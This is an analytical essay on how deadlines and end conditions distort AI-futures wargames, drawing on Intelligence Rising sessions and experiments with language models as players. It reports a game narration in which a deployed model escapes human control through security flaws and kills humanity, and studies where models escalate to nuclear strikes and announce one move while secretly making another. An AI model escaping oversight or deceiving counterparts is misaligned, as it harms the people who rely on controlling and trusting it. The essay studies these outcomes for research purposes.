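Companies postpone difficult work in a similar way. They put most of their researchers on making AI more capable, then rush to staff the missing safety research, or press others to do it, when the most advanced systems are almost within reach. Players who know the game has one turn left also know they will never have to deal with most of the consequences of an unsafe system.

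In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacks to stop the leader from completing radically transformative AI. For example, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is close and launch a joint cyberattack to halt its research or steal the result. Military force seldom matters much before this stage, except around Taiwan, but near the end teams have sent troops and used autonomous weapons and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that war never improves the ending. It destroys data centres and safety research, kills or scatters the researchers, and gives the survivors a strong reason to deploy whatever they have.

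The rules encourage some of this, because military, cyber and diplomatic power all count towards victory. A government that seized a rival's computers on an ordinary turn would face sanctions, retaliation and angry voters on the next one. If it seized them on the last turn, it would keep them, and the facilitator could only describe the consequences in the closing narration. The lack of a later turn may also help explain why no team held back a finished system.

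These accounts rely heavily on the memories of three facilitators. They had a form for recording each game's early, middle, late and final stages, but filled it in for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client. The accounts use phrases such as "usually" and "quite a few" instead of numbers, so readers can't compare how often agreements failed in the final turn with how often they failed earlier. The 17 forms might allow a rough count.

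### Why real danger might also peak at the end

Real leaders might attack at the same moment for good reasons unrelated to the end of a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that a state could see a rival's radically transformative AI as a threat to its existence, because whoever has it may gain a decisive and lasting advantage. The state in second place would then feel justified in taking enormous risks to stop the deployment.

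The mathematics of repeated games also supports this explanation. Cooperation depends on the chance that each side will still be able to reward or punish the other later, and a decisive advantage would remove that chance. Suppose two governments reconsider an agreement every year, with the payoffs used above. If they see a 10 per cent chance that one of them will gain permanent dominance in the coming year, δ is 0.9 and the agreement can hold. If an AI breakthrough raises their estimate to 60 per cent, δ falls to 0.4, below the threshold. An agreement that has worked for ten years could then collapse within months, even though nobody has set a last turn.

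A race can also create pressure without a turn limit. Russell says he has used a fixed number of turns in only a third of his wargames. In most of his two-player games he prefers to let the players put pressure on each other, because an opponent who is two points from victory forces the other player to act immediately. AI futures games already contain this pressure, since every team can see what will happen if a rival reaches the top of the technology tree first.

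One observation favours the realistic explanation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that the best outcomes often require treaties guaranteeing each state's independence after radically transformative AI arrives. If the clock alone caused the violence, a promise about the years after the game should make little difference, because players will never see those years. The promise does seem to matter, which suggests that at least some players are thinking about the imagined future and not just the end of the session. This is weak evidence, because groups that negotiate such a treaty are probably more cooperative in the first place.

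The two explanations are especially hard to separate in Intelligence Rising because the depth of the technology tree tends to make the race and the session finish together. Their predictions differ only when a team gets close to finishing the race with several turns left, or when the session ends with nobody close.

### Language models with and without a deadline

The clearest comparison of games with and without a deadline comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which language models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of the three models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose what they would actually do. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack.

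In nine games the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory then won. A side could also win earlier by gaining a large enough lead. Payne gave each option a number that the models couldn't see, such as 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack.

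| Model | Average level of action, open-ended games | Average level of action, deadline games | Games won against other models, open-ended | Games won against other models, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In the open-ended games it was restrained and lost every time to the other models. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of those games and in all of its deadline games. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. It twice reached all-out nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents then escalated.

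The other two models hardly changed their average level of action. The effect of a deadline therefore depends on who is playing, and an average over all the players could hide it. The deadline still changed Claude's results, because Claude didn't expect its opponent to change. On turn 11 of a twelve-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. A leader in an AI race could make the same mistake by judging a desperate rival on how it behaved when it still had time.

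Six of the twelve deadline games ended more than two turns early, so not all of the violence came near the deadline. The other six ended on the deadline or within two turns of it, including two that finished exactly on the deadline with a decisive nuclear strike.

Even the open-ended games had a last turn, turn 40, and two of them reached it. In one, Claude announced on that turn that it would move short-range nuclear weapons forward, but instead threatened to strike GPT-5.2's cities unless GPT-5.2 surrendered. In the other, GPT-5.2 played itself, and neither copy did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. Two games prove little, but Claude's move is what the theory of a known ending would predict, even though the game had seemed to have no deadline.

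The main weakness of the comparison is that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in world power. In the deadline games, the models fought over minerals that only one side could keep, feared a surprise nuclear attack, faced the overthrow of their government or confronted each other in a military standoff. In the surprise-attack scenario, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive, which might well make them more aggressive even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, though he thinks the deadline is the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

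He also says that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the surprise-attack scenario when nobody enforced the deadline. That comparison would be much fairer, but his list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario. The strongest evidence is probably GPT-5.2's reasoning, which refers directly to the lack of another turn. A cleaner experiment would run each story twice, with the same wording and scoring, and change only whether the models are told when it ends.

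The results are also better evidence about these models than about people. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. None of his three models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly, whereas human players sometimes back down. Newer models have since replaced all three. The findings are most useful to designers who use language models to play missing teams or to test a game before people play it. A model that seems peaceful in an open-ended test may behave very differently once the instructions include a final turn.

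### Attention narrows in the final turns

A known ending changes what players pay attention to as well as how they treat each other. Russell, in *Time Distortion in Wargames*, observes that wargamers naturally concentrate on less and less of the map as the game nears its end. If two turns remain and victory depends on one or two spaces, a player won't spend much time moving troops elsewhere. Play narrows to those spaces and the few units fighting over them, although in the battle being represented, the rest of both armies would presumably still be active.

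In the last turn of an AI futures game, the equivalent of those spaces might be a single data centre. Suppose four teams have spent ten years of game time dealing with unemployment, disinformation, chip exports and two elections. With half an hour left, Alphabet is about to finish its system and China is deciding whether to attack. The teams will probably use all their actions on that confrontation. Nobody asks what the unemployed are doing or how Europe reacts, so the facilitator doesn't resolve those questions and the written scenario leaves them out. A reader could easily conclude that the earlier problems had gone away, or that they don't matter once AI becomes powerful enough.

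Narrow attention is partly realistic, since a president in a nuclear crisis isn't thinking about school policy. But thousands of other officials would still be at work, and some might find a way out that the president had missed. In a game with two or three players per team, nobody is left to do this. Players may overlook a deal that depends on a third country or on the companies' investors because those parties have dropped out of the conversation.

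The facilitator can counteract this in a few minutes by reading out a short list of unresolved problems at the start of the last turn and asking each team for one sentence about any it plans to neglect. The written scenario can then distinguish problems the players solved from problems they ran out of time to discuss.

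## Deciding what stops the game and how the ending is told

By choosing an end condition, the designer also chooses which endings are possible. Suppose a game reaches January 2035 with a shaky treaty between the United States and China, high unemployment, and AGI about three years away. If the game has a fixed number of turns and this was the last, the written scenario ends with the treaty in force. If play continues until somebody builds AGI, the scenario goes on to its deployment and probably ends in triumph or disaster. If the first team to gain a decisive advantage wins, China may end the game that afternoon by breaking into every American laboratory.

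### What each end condition makes likely

A turn limit tends to produce mixed, unfinished worlds. One example is the 2035 that Avin and colleagues describe, in which the unemployed are content and there are rumours of AGI. Such endings are realistic in that history rarely settles everything in one year. But a turn limit leaves out effects that take longer than the period the game covers, so players in a twelve-year game never learn how a safety law works out after fifteen years. If players know the limit, it also encourages them to betray each other near the end.

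A turn limit can also cut a story off in the middle. In Berkeley in 2026, D. Scott Phoenix tested The Endgame, his three-round game for about 40 players, before showing it to AI executives at a conference. Teams played AI companies, governments, investors and "the Public". The three players who made up the Public grumbled for two rounds and then launched some sort of coup against the American government, but the game ended before anybody resolved it. A scenario based on this session could include the attempted coup, but not whether it would work. Designers can avoid this by reserving the last ten minutes for results and allowing no new actions during that time.

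When the session ends because time runs out, the final date depends on how fast the group played. The earlier example of six half-hour turns ends in 2039. A group that negotiates carefully and takes 45 minutes over each turn gets only to 2035, perhaps before anyone can build AGI. Someone comparing the two sessions might mistake the effect of playing fewer turns for evidence that careful negotiation delays AGI.

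Victory conditions make endings with a clear winner more likely. In Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, the American team has to keep its lead in AI, keep the country stable and stop anyone else from gaining unchecked power. The Chinese team has to close the gap in computing power, and the European team has to prevent any single actor from dominating. A balanced world might satisfy all three teams, but each team also has four private scores from 0 to 100 and the highest combined score wins, so teams have less reason to settle for one. The published rules include no collective loss, so a team could presumably finish first in a ruined world. Nothing after the last round counts, so a team can raise its score in ways that anger allies who would have retaliated a year later.

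A victory can also stop a game before AI reaches the top level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this occasionally happens in Intelligence Rising when one side's cyber power gives it a decisive advantage. The game then leaves out the years in which the losers resist or the winner has to govern.

Collective loss conditions give rivals a shared interest in avoiding disaster, but they rule out recovery. Intelligence Rising has a score for global stability, which might start at 7 out of 10 and fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. If everyone lost at zero, the same rate of decline would end the game around turn six, and the players would never find out whether a society that unstable could recover.

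If play continues until AI crosses a technology threshold, every game that finishes contains advanced AI. A game in which progress stalls can only run out of time, and the organisers may not write it up. Ending at the threshold also tends to stop the story just when the new technology begins to change people's lives.

With a scripted finale, the organisers write the last scene before play begins. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare the outcomes of simple decision games to a Choose Your Own Adventure book, whose author has already written every ending. Players can't reach a future that the organisers didn't think of. However, a script can guarantee that some groups play a future that rarely arises without one, such as a long plateau. RAND's exercises don't need a finale because Smith and colleagues end them with the players' advice to the government.

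Whatever stops play, the facilitator usually tells the players what happened next, and this narration can add a great deal to the story. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The teams raced one another and neglected safety research, and in the game's 2027 one of them deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control through security flaws it discovered, and used new nanotechnology to kill all humans.

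The players in Paris chose to race and to deploy. They presumably didn't choose nanotechnology, or extinction instead of a serious accident, so those parts of the story probably reflect the moderator's beliefs about AI. A written scenario should label which events the players caused, which came from dice rolls and which the narrator added.

### Victory, loss and the safety roll in Intelligence Rising

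When the designers of Intelligence Rising moved it online, they wrote formal victory conditions for each team and collective loss conditions. Each team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone.

If each of *k* teams deploys a safe system with probability *p*, and the rolls are independent, the probability of a good ending is *p*ᵏ. The values of *p* in this table are illustrative.

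| Teams that deploy | Good ending if each system is 70% likely to be safe | Good ending if each system is 90% likely to be safe | Safety each system needs for an even chance of a good ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 49% | 81% | 71% |
| 3 | 34% | 73% | 79% |
| 4 | 24% | 66% | 84% |

Treating the safety of each team's system as independent is a strong assumption. Real companies read the same safety research, and if they all rely on one method, a flaw in it could affect all of them. In the extreme case, where the systems are either all safe or all unsafe, three teams have a 70 per cent chance of a good ending rather than 34 per cent.

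A facilitator can represent the middle ground with one roll for the shared method and another for each team's use of it. If the method has an 80 per cent chance of working and each team has an 87.5 per cent chance of applying it correctly, each system is still 70 per cent likely to be safe, but the chance that all three are safe rises to 54 per cent. Teams also gain a reason to improve the shared method together, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues think could be critical in reality.

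The other strong assumption is that one unsafe system ruins everything, however many safe ones exist. That may be right if an unsafe AI can do irreversible damage before anybody reacts. But a company with a safe and very capable system might use it to find and contain a rival's unsafe one, especially if it has a lead of several months. The rule leaves out this possibility. It also leaves out an accident that kills thousands of people and frightens governments into acting. A designer could allow for both by letting each safe system roll once to contain the damage.

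Even excellent play can't guarantee a good ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a dice roll is typically still necessary when the teams have agreed to wait for very strong evidence of safety and nobody has broken the agreement. The roll represents the difficulty of governing AI worldwide and of making it safe. They think everyone should find it unacceptable that humanity's survival comes down to dice in nearly all of these games. The warning is fair, but how often the dice produce a disaster depends on the odds the designers chose. The facilitators also differed over how to judge a system's safety, so the same play might have ended in disaster for one group and success for another.

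A reader who knows only who won may not know how good the ending was. The three facilitators live in Britain and the United States and are committed to Western values, but over the years they came to accept a Chinese victory in the race as a possible outcome, especially if a treaty protected the independence of Western states. They consider that far better than a global catastrophe. If a scenario reports only that the United States lost, readers can't tell which of these outcomes occurred.

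### Why no team held back a finished system

No team took up the facilitator's offer to delay deployment for the sake of safety. Ignorance is an unlikely reason, since many of the players already knew about AI safety, and those running companies had spent much of the game lecturing governments about it.

The scoring is a better explanation. Suppose a team gets 1 point for deploying a safe system, and nothing if the system is unsafe or if the team never deploys. Its system is 70 per cent likely to be safe now, and another turn of safety work would raise that to 90 per cent. On the last turn, deploying earns 0.7 points on average, while waiting earns nothing because the game ends before the team can deploy the safer system.

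If there is another turn, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − *r*) points, where *r* is the chance that a rival deploys first and leaves the team with nothing. This is more than the 0.7 points for deploying at once only if *r* is below 22 per cent. So a team in a close race would often deploy at once even with plenty of turns left, and a real company might do the same. On the final turn, however, the team should deploy even if no rival is close.

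Players do sometimes pause earlier in the game, before anyone has AGI, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such caution is perhaps less realistic. So players have accepted delay when later turns remained, but never once they had a finished system, which usually happens near the end of the game. This fits the scoring explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a finished system is more tempting than an unfinished one.

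The choice may also fall to the player with the most to gain. When the American government and the AI companies form a partnership, the companies often keep the final decision about deployment. A president who would rather wait then has to overrule a partner in the few minutes left.

Designers can make waiting a real choice by stating what it scores. If a team that ends the game at peace with an undeployed system scored 0.8, waiting on the last turn would beat a deployment worth 0.7. The facilitator could also add an epilogue, lasting a couple of minutes, for any team that waited. A first roll would determine whether a rival deployed first, and the team would then make its safety roll, set two years later, at the better odds. Without a rule like one of these, the finding that nobody waits is weak evidence of what real companies would do.

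### Whether to have win conditions at all

A game designer who played The Endgame in Berkeley began planning a successor and had to decide how anyone could win it. Ordinary board-game victory conditions didn't seem to fit, because if superintelligence could kill everyone, it makes little sense to award the game to whoever controls a certain share of the world's data centres.

Option 1 was to give each faction its own very specific win conditions, probably known to all the players. If the AI met its conditions, everyone else would lose, so the human factions would have to keep the AI in check while trying to sabotage one another. Semi-cooperative board games often work this way, and the setup resembles the position of real governments that fear both AI and their rivals.

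Option 2 was to have no win conditions and let the simulation run. The designer thought this seemed more scientific because players wouldn't be chasing invented targets. But the designer wanted the game to be satisfying as well as informative, and found a game with no way to win unsatisfying.

Option 1 makes endings easier to recognise and compare, but the designers have to anticipate what will matter when they write the win conditions. Suppose the American team wins if its companies lead in AI and no foreign army holds Taiwan. The players may then ignore mass unemployment because it isn't in their win conditions, and a reader could mistake that neglect for a prediction about American politics. The designers also have to define who the players are. The Berkeley testers disagreed about whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or people misusing powerful AI, so a win for that team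 could mean either human extinction or a crime committed by people.

Option 2 leaves players free to decide what a good result is, but it doesn't remove their motives. A player running China without instructions will still bring assumptions about what China wants, and a bored one may start a war for entertainment. A game could also combine the two options by having each team write down at the start what it would regard as success, without any points attached, and judge itself in the debrief. In Avin and colleagues' early games, players similarly assessed afterwards how well their role had done against its goal.

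For a game meant to produce scenarios, Option 2 is probably the better starting point, because players who are given specific win conditions know in advance which stories they are supposed to produce. Option 1 suits a game that has to hold the attention of people who have never thought about AI.

### Two written endings and an exercise meant to explore others

*AI 2027* has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Its writers worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular conclusion. This process led to the race ending, which goes terribly for humanity. They then wrote the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

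The race ending is therefore where the writers' forecast led, while the slowdown ending is one they went looking for. Readers who see two buttons at the bottom of a page may still assume that the endings are about equally likely. MIRI's commentary calls the race ending the only realistic path of the two and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. That is a contested judgement about how hard it is to make AI safe, but in any scenario or game with several endings, the number of good ones doesn't indicate how likely a good ending is.

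Adler describes the purpose of the AI Futures exercise as exploring what could happen beyond the two written endings, in the hope that the players would find a peaceful one. According to the AI Futures Project, every run is different. In some, governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some runs and is misaligned in others. Cyberattacks always happen, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few runs have escalated into a third world war.

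The outcomes vary in who ends up in control and how violently, but much less in what AI can do by then. Most runs finish with superintelligence, as both written endings do, so players mostly explore different ways of reaching the same technology.

The same team, AI Futures Project, has since written a scenario that the exercise could hardly reach. In *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team recommends this future rather than predicting it, but considers it plausible enough to aim for. At three months a turn, the ten extra years would take 40 turns, or 20 hours of play. Players in a four-hour session can sign the agreement that begins such a delay, but they can't play through the decade of inspections, elections and temptations that would test it.

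### Futures that most endings leave out

A long plateau is the easiest future to leave out. A game that ends when AI reaches a technology threshold excludes it by definition, and a designer who wants an exciting game has little reason to include it. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, does include it. CFG built its five scenarios around whether automated research drives AI quickly towards fully autonomous general-purpose agents or progress levels off into narrower systems, and whether one dominant actor controls development or several compete. Each scenario has two paths, which gives ten endings.

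A designer could borrow this by secretly drawing a card before the session to set the path of AI progress. If one card in five meant a plateau after the second turn, players could no longer assume that whoever races hardest will soon reach the top. The three-month doubling that Jaffe and Sherburn measured shows no sign of a plateau so far, so one in five may be too high for the next couple of years, but it seems reasonable for a game that runs to 2039.

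Slow decline, such as a government's growing dependence on AI advice, is harder to play because no single turn contains a crisis. Players with two actions a turn will spend them on a crisis such as a blockade of Taiwan instead. In 2020 Avin and colleagues were exploring versions of their game with less dramatic changes and more detail about nearer-term technologies.

A game can also lose a possible ending when players refuse to believe in it and the facilitator gives way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players often resist the idea that one company could become rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators suspect that people find such extreme outcomes hard to imagine, and they cite the East India Company, a private business that dominated much of its world in the 1700s. The players may still be right about how markets work.

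If a crisis ends the game, players can't play out the recovery. What survivors do after a limited nuclear exchange or an AI accident that kills 50,000 people may matter more than anything before it. Governments might finally agree on inspections, or they might rebuild faster and more recklessly. To explore these outcomes, the designer has to count such events as damage and let play continue, declaring a collective loss only when nobody is left to make decisions.

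Life after advanced AI arrives gets the least attention. Victory conditions and technology thresholds both stop play when someone deploys a working system, so a safe deployment seems to solve the problem. Someone would still have to decide who controls the system, who receives the wealth it creates, and whether a rival state may build its own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask what would stop China, if it built such a system first, from breaking a promise to let Western states develop their own. A game that ends at deployment can include that promise, but it stops before players can see whether China keeps it.

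The practical way to explore what happens after an ending is to start a separate game there. Players could begin with the final situation of an earlier session, such as a safe Chinese system and a treaty protecting other states, and spend four hours dealing with the consequences. They would have to invent much of the technology, so their choices would be weak evidence about what people will do. They might still discover that the treaty, which the earlier players had celebrated, has no rule about who may switch the system off.

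### The case for a clear ending

Many organisers want a clear ending because they are teaching rather than forecasting. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris session, told TIME that he hoped players would leave with a more visceral sense of "how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". A session that stops before the outcome is clear is unlikely to have that effect. However, TIME points out that the rules are based on the assumption that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. If that assumption is wrong, players will learn to feel urgency about the wrong thing.

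A definite result also gives players something to explain in the debrief. If the game ends in catastrophe, they can trace it back through the deployment, the failed treaty and the lie that one of them told two hours earlier. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that much of a wargame's value lies in how and why players reach their decisions, especially when they play only once or twice, and calls the debrief essential for bringing out that reasoning. On this view, even an implausible ending can be useful if it makes players explain their decisions.

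There is some evidence that it works. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say players' beliefs can change a great deal, and that playing makes it normal to talk about possibilities that might seem too speculative to discuss at work. These are the facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after games, so they can't show how long the changes last or whether the ending caused them.

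A vivid ending can make one roll of the dice feel like the inevitable result of everything before it. Facilitators can keep the drama and correct this impression by telling players the odds. If three teams deployed systems that were each 70 per cent likely to be safe, and the dice led to a catastrophe, the same decisions would have ended well about one time in three. The facilitator can then take two minutes to describe that better outcome too, and ask the players whether they would have judged their choices differently.

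## Checking whether a result came from the clock

If a game ends with a cyberattack on turn six, that one game can't show whether the AI race caused the attack or the players attacked because it was the last turn. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how military wargames fail, treats this as a matter of validity, which it defines as the extent to which a wargame's problems are real and not products of the game itself. Designers can check by rerunning the game with a different clock but the same imagined world and seeing which events change.

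### Moving the end

If most six-turn games have had a crisis on the last turn, the main test is to run the same game with eight turns. The opening situation, turn length, research rules and injects stay the same, and the organisers tell every group at the start how many turns it will play. Something in the situation probably causes the crises if they still come on turn six, but the clock probably causes them if they move to turn eight.

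The organisers should write down beforehand what counts as a crisis, such as an attack on another team, a broken treaty, or the deployment of a system whose makers doubt it is safe. Otherwise, a facilitator who expects a last-turn effect may see crises where the theory predicts them. Ideally, someone who doesn't know how long each game was meant to last would count the crises from the records.

Turn six is the most useful turn to compare, because both groups play it and, until then, the two versions differ only in what the players know about the future. Turn eight is harder to interpret, because by then the players have been at the table for an extra hour and may be tired or bored.

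AI also has to advance on the same dates in both versions. A facilitator who likes to bring AGI into the story just before the end will delay it by two turns in the longer game. The crises would then move to turn eight, but the players might be reacting to AGI rather than the end of the session.

The clock may well be only part of the cause. If 80 per cent of six-turn games have a crisis on turn six, but only 40 per cent of eight-turn games do, the nearness of the end accounts for about half of the turn-six crises in the six-turn games.

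A known end can also change play long before the last turn. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of language models choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game, which otherwise stopped after ten periods. In one version the models knew about this limit, and in the other Chupilkin told them only that the number of periods was unknown. War broke out in 52 of the 80 games with a hidden end and in all 80 with a known end. In the known-end games, 60 wars came in period one and only one came in period ten. Some models had reasoned back from the last period and concluded that they should attack at once.

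Anyone who looked for violence only in the last period would have found one war and concluded that the ending had no effect. A designer should therefore compare crises on every turn and include some games in which the players don't know when play will stop. Without those games, the six-turn and eight-turn groups might both panic early, and the ending would appear to make no difference. Early panic is less likely with human players, because their agreements usually unravel more slowly.

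### Three variants

| Test | What changes | What would point to the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Move the end | The game has eight turns instead of six | Crises move from turn six to turn eight |
| Halve the turns | Each turn covers one year instead of two | Developers tie less often and governments react sooner |
| Conceal the last turn | Players don't know how many turns there are | There are fewer crises over the whole game |
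| Add a turn | Play continues after the announced end | Teams try to undo what they did on the "last" turn |

Hiding the last turn is the easiest variant, because every game has the same length and only the announcement differs. Players can still guess the ending from the timetable, so the organisers should book the room for longer than they need. The facilitator may also give the ending away by building up to a climax, so a colleague can keep the number of turns in a sealed envelope and stop the game after the last one.

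Halving the turn length is harder, because the designer has to keep AI progress at the same pace. In Intelligence Rising, for example, the team with three units of talent took about 11 years on average to climb the technology tree, rolling every two years. If it rolled every year, it would take less than six. Halving its chance of completing a level on each roll restores the average, but lets a lucky team finish in four years instead of eight. It is safer to use the same fixed dates for the main AI advances in both versions.

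The designer also has to cut the number of actions in each one-year turn from two to one, so that governments can take the same number of actions per year as before. If they kept two, they could do twice as much per year, and an improvement might come from the extra actions instead of the chance to react sooner.

The short turns should apply from the beginning, because changing the turn length during play can give players information. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played a computer wargame with his radars off until the turns dropped from two minutes to 30 seconds. He inferred that missiles were on their way, so he switched on his radars and fired at them. Players in an AI game who see two-year turns become three-month turns will likewise guess that something big is about to happen.

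To add a turn, the facilitator lets the players finish turn six believing it is the last, then announces a seventh. Before revealing the results of turn six, the facilitator asks each team to write down anything it would now take back. The question comes before the results because a team that has just lost a war will regret attacking even if the clock didn't influence its decision. A team that regrets its attack before seeing the results probably attacked partly because it expected no consequences, while a team that stands by the attack and plans another probably had reasons within the story.

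The extra turn also lets players see the results of their last actions. Weuve and colleagues list as a common fault that a scenario ends too early in game time to show these results. But the surprise works only once with each group, and people who have heard about it will always have some doubt when told that a turn is the last.

### How many games it takes

A few games could easily give a misleading answer by chance. Suppose the true share of games with a crisis on turn six is *p*₁ = 80 per cent when the game has six turns and *p*₂ = 40 per cent when it has eight. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power. Such a test reports a difference in only 5 per cent of experiments when there is none, and detects a real difference of the assumed size in 80 per cent. If *p̄* is the average of the two shares, the number of games needed for each version is

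*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

With *p̄* = 0.6, the numerator is about 3.57 and the denominator is 0.16, so *n* is 22.3. The designer needs 23 games of each version, or 46 in all. An exact test for small samples would need about 28 of each.

| Games with a turn-six crisis, if the game has six turns | Games with a turn-six crisis, if it has eight | Games needed in all | Time needed at Intelligence Rising's pace |
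|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20 | under 2 years |
| 80% | 40% | 46 | about 4 years |
| 80% | 60% | 164 | about 15 years |

The last column uses the 43 sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, held over nearly four years. Even if the 17 sessions with documentation forms had been an experiment comparing two endings, they would have been too few to reliably detect a drop from 80 to 20 per cent.

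Counting players or decisions instead of games doesn't help. Ten players who take six turns together don't provide 60 independent observations, because an attack on turn two affects every later decision. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a simple AI race game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, and treat the whole race as the main unit of evidence.

Shorter games would make the test more practical. Smith and colleagues ran RAND's two-hour Robot Insurgency exercise four times in two months, and at that rate 46 sessions would take about two years. The exercise has only two turns, so the organisers could do little to change when it ends, but they could vary the simulated time between the turns from a day to three months.

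### No published comparison

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI futures games in which only the turn length or the ending changed. Smith and colleagues came close, running four groups through nearly the same scenario, but they didn't vary the clock. Sentient Futures, the organisation behind the Warsaw wargame about animals and AGI, ran the AI Futures exercise once unchanged, ran it again with a new scenario about animal welfare, and then modified it further for Warsaw. Because so much changed at once, any difference between the sessions could have several causes.

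Some Intelligence Rising sessions have four turns and others six, so they may already provide an unplanned version of the test. If attacks tend to come on turn four in the short games and turn six in the long ones, their timing depends on when the session ends. The existing forms probably don't show this, because they divide each game into stages that depend on when it stopped, so an attack in the "end" stage could have come on turn four or turn six. Recording the turn number on the form would solve the problem for future sessions.

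### Cheaper evidence

Many wargamers would doubt that 46 games are worth the trouble. Weuve and colleagues say that treating wargames as sources of scientific evidence is generally not useful. They think analysts should study a wargame as good historians study the past, by examining why people made their decisions and how other choices might have changed events. This is a strong objection to using games to measure how likely a war over AI is, but a weaker one to the moved-end test, which measures only how the game affects its players. A designer can also use their approach to collect evidence from a single session.

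A simple log would record the turn, the game date, the real time and the level of AI for every major action. Online sessions of Intelligence Rising used Discord, a messaging service that timestamps each message, so part of the log may already exist. With enough entries, a designer can check whether attacks become more common when a rival nears AGI or when half an hour of play is left. Sessions are most informative when these happen at different times, such as when a team nears AGI on turn three of six. The log may also show whether players change course when a late start forces the facilitator to announce on turn four that turn five will be the last.

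The players can also explain their late moves. Stephen Downes-Martin, a contributor to *Wargame Pathologies*, estimates that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone records it immediately. The facilitator can ask each team to write one sentence with every major action, explaining why it is acting now and not a turn earlier or later. After the game, the facilitator can ask whether the team would have done the same with two more turns to play. This question should come second because it suggests an answer.

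Such explanations probably understate the effect of the ending, because people don't always know why they acted and may prefer a reason that suits their role. Even the language models in Chupilkin's experiment didn't consistently mention the ending. All the games with a known end finished in war, but only 27 per cent of the models' written reasons consisted mainly of reasoning back from the last period.

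If only a few games can be run, pairing sessions of different lengths makes the comparison more informative. Five of the 43 Intelligence Rising sessions were held at conferences and had 20 to 60 participants, while most others had 8 to 12. A conference group of 40 could therefore fill four tables, with two playing six turns and two playing eight. The organisers should assign people to tables at random and have the facilitators swap versions at the next conference, so that a facilitator's habits aren't mistaken for an effect of the clock.

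War on the Rocks points out that comparing even a few games of each kind can reveal trends, although the sample is too small for statistical analysis. A very clear result can be an exception. Suppose all four six-turn games have a crisis on turn six and none of the four eight-turn games do. If the game's length made no difference, all four crises would fall in the same version by chance only one time in 35. Three crises in one version and one in the other would prove very little.

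A designer can run some checks without players. A short program can roll the dice for the technology tree thousands of times, with each team dividing its talent in a typical way. If two teams reach the top together in most of those runs, the designer doesn't need rivalry between the players to explain the ties.

### Language models as players

Language models can play far more games than people can, so a designer could use them to test several turn lengths and endings before inviting anyone to a session. Chupilkin, for example, ran 320 games, with four models each playing 20 games under each of four sets of rules. The main thing to avoid is changing the scenario along with the deadline, as happened in Payne's experiment, described earlier.

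Chupilkin's comparison avoids that mistake, but his models couldn't talk to each other in the version with a known end. Most AI futures games have a known end and let players talk. When he let the models send public messages in a separate version with a hidden end, the share of games that ended in war fell from 65 to 42.5 per cent. With a known end, talking might prevent some of the early attacks, or the players might use it to deceive one another until the last turn.

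Models also vary less than people in how they play. Pham and colleagues studied a race in which each player chooses in every round between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize but may lose everything, and the risk grows with the share of unsafe choices. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time, while the averages for seven models ranged from 17 to 83 per cent. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of choices into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, but every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. Four copies of one model could therefore give very consistent results about a setting that affects human groups in many different ways.

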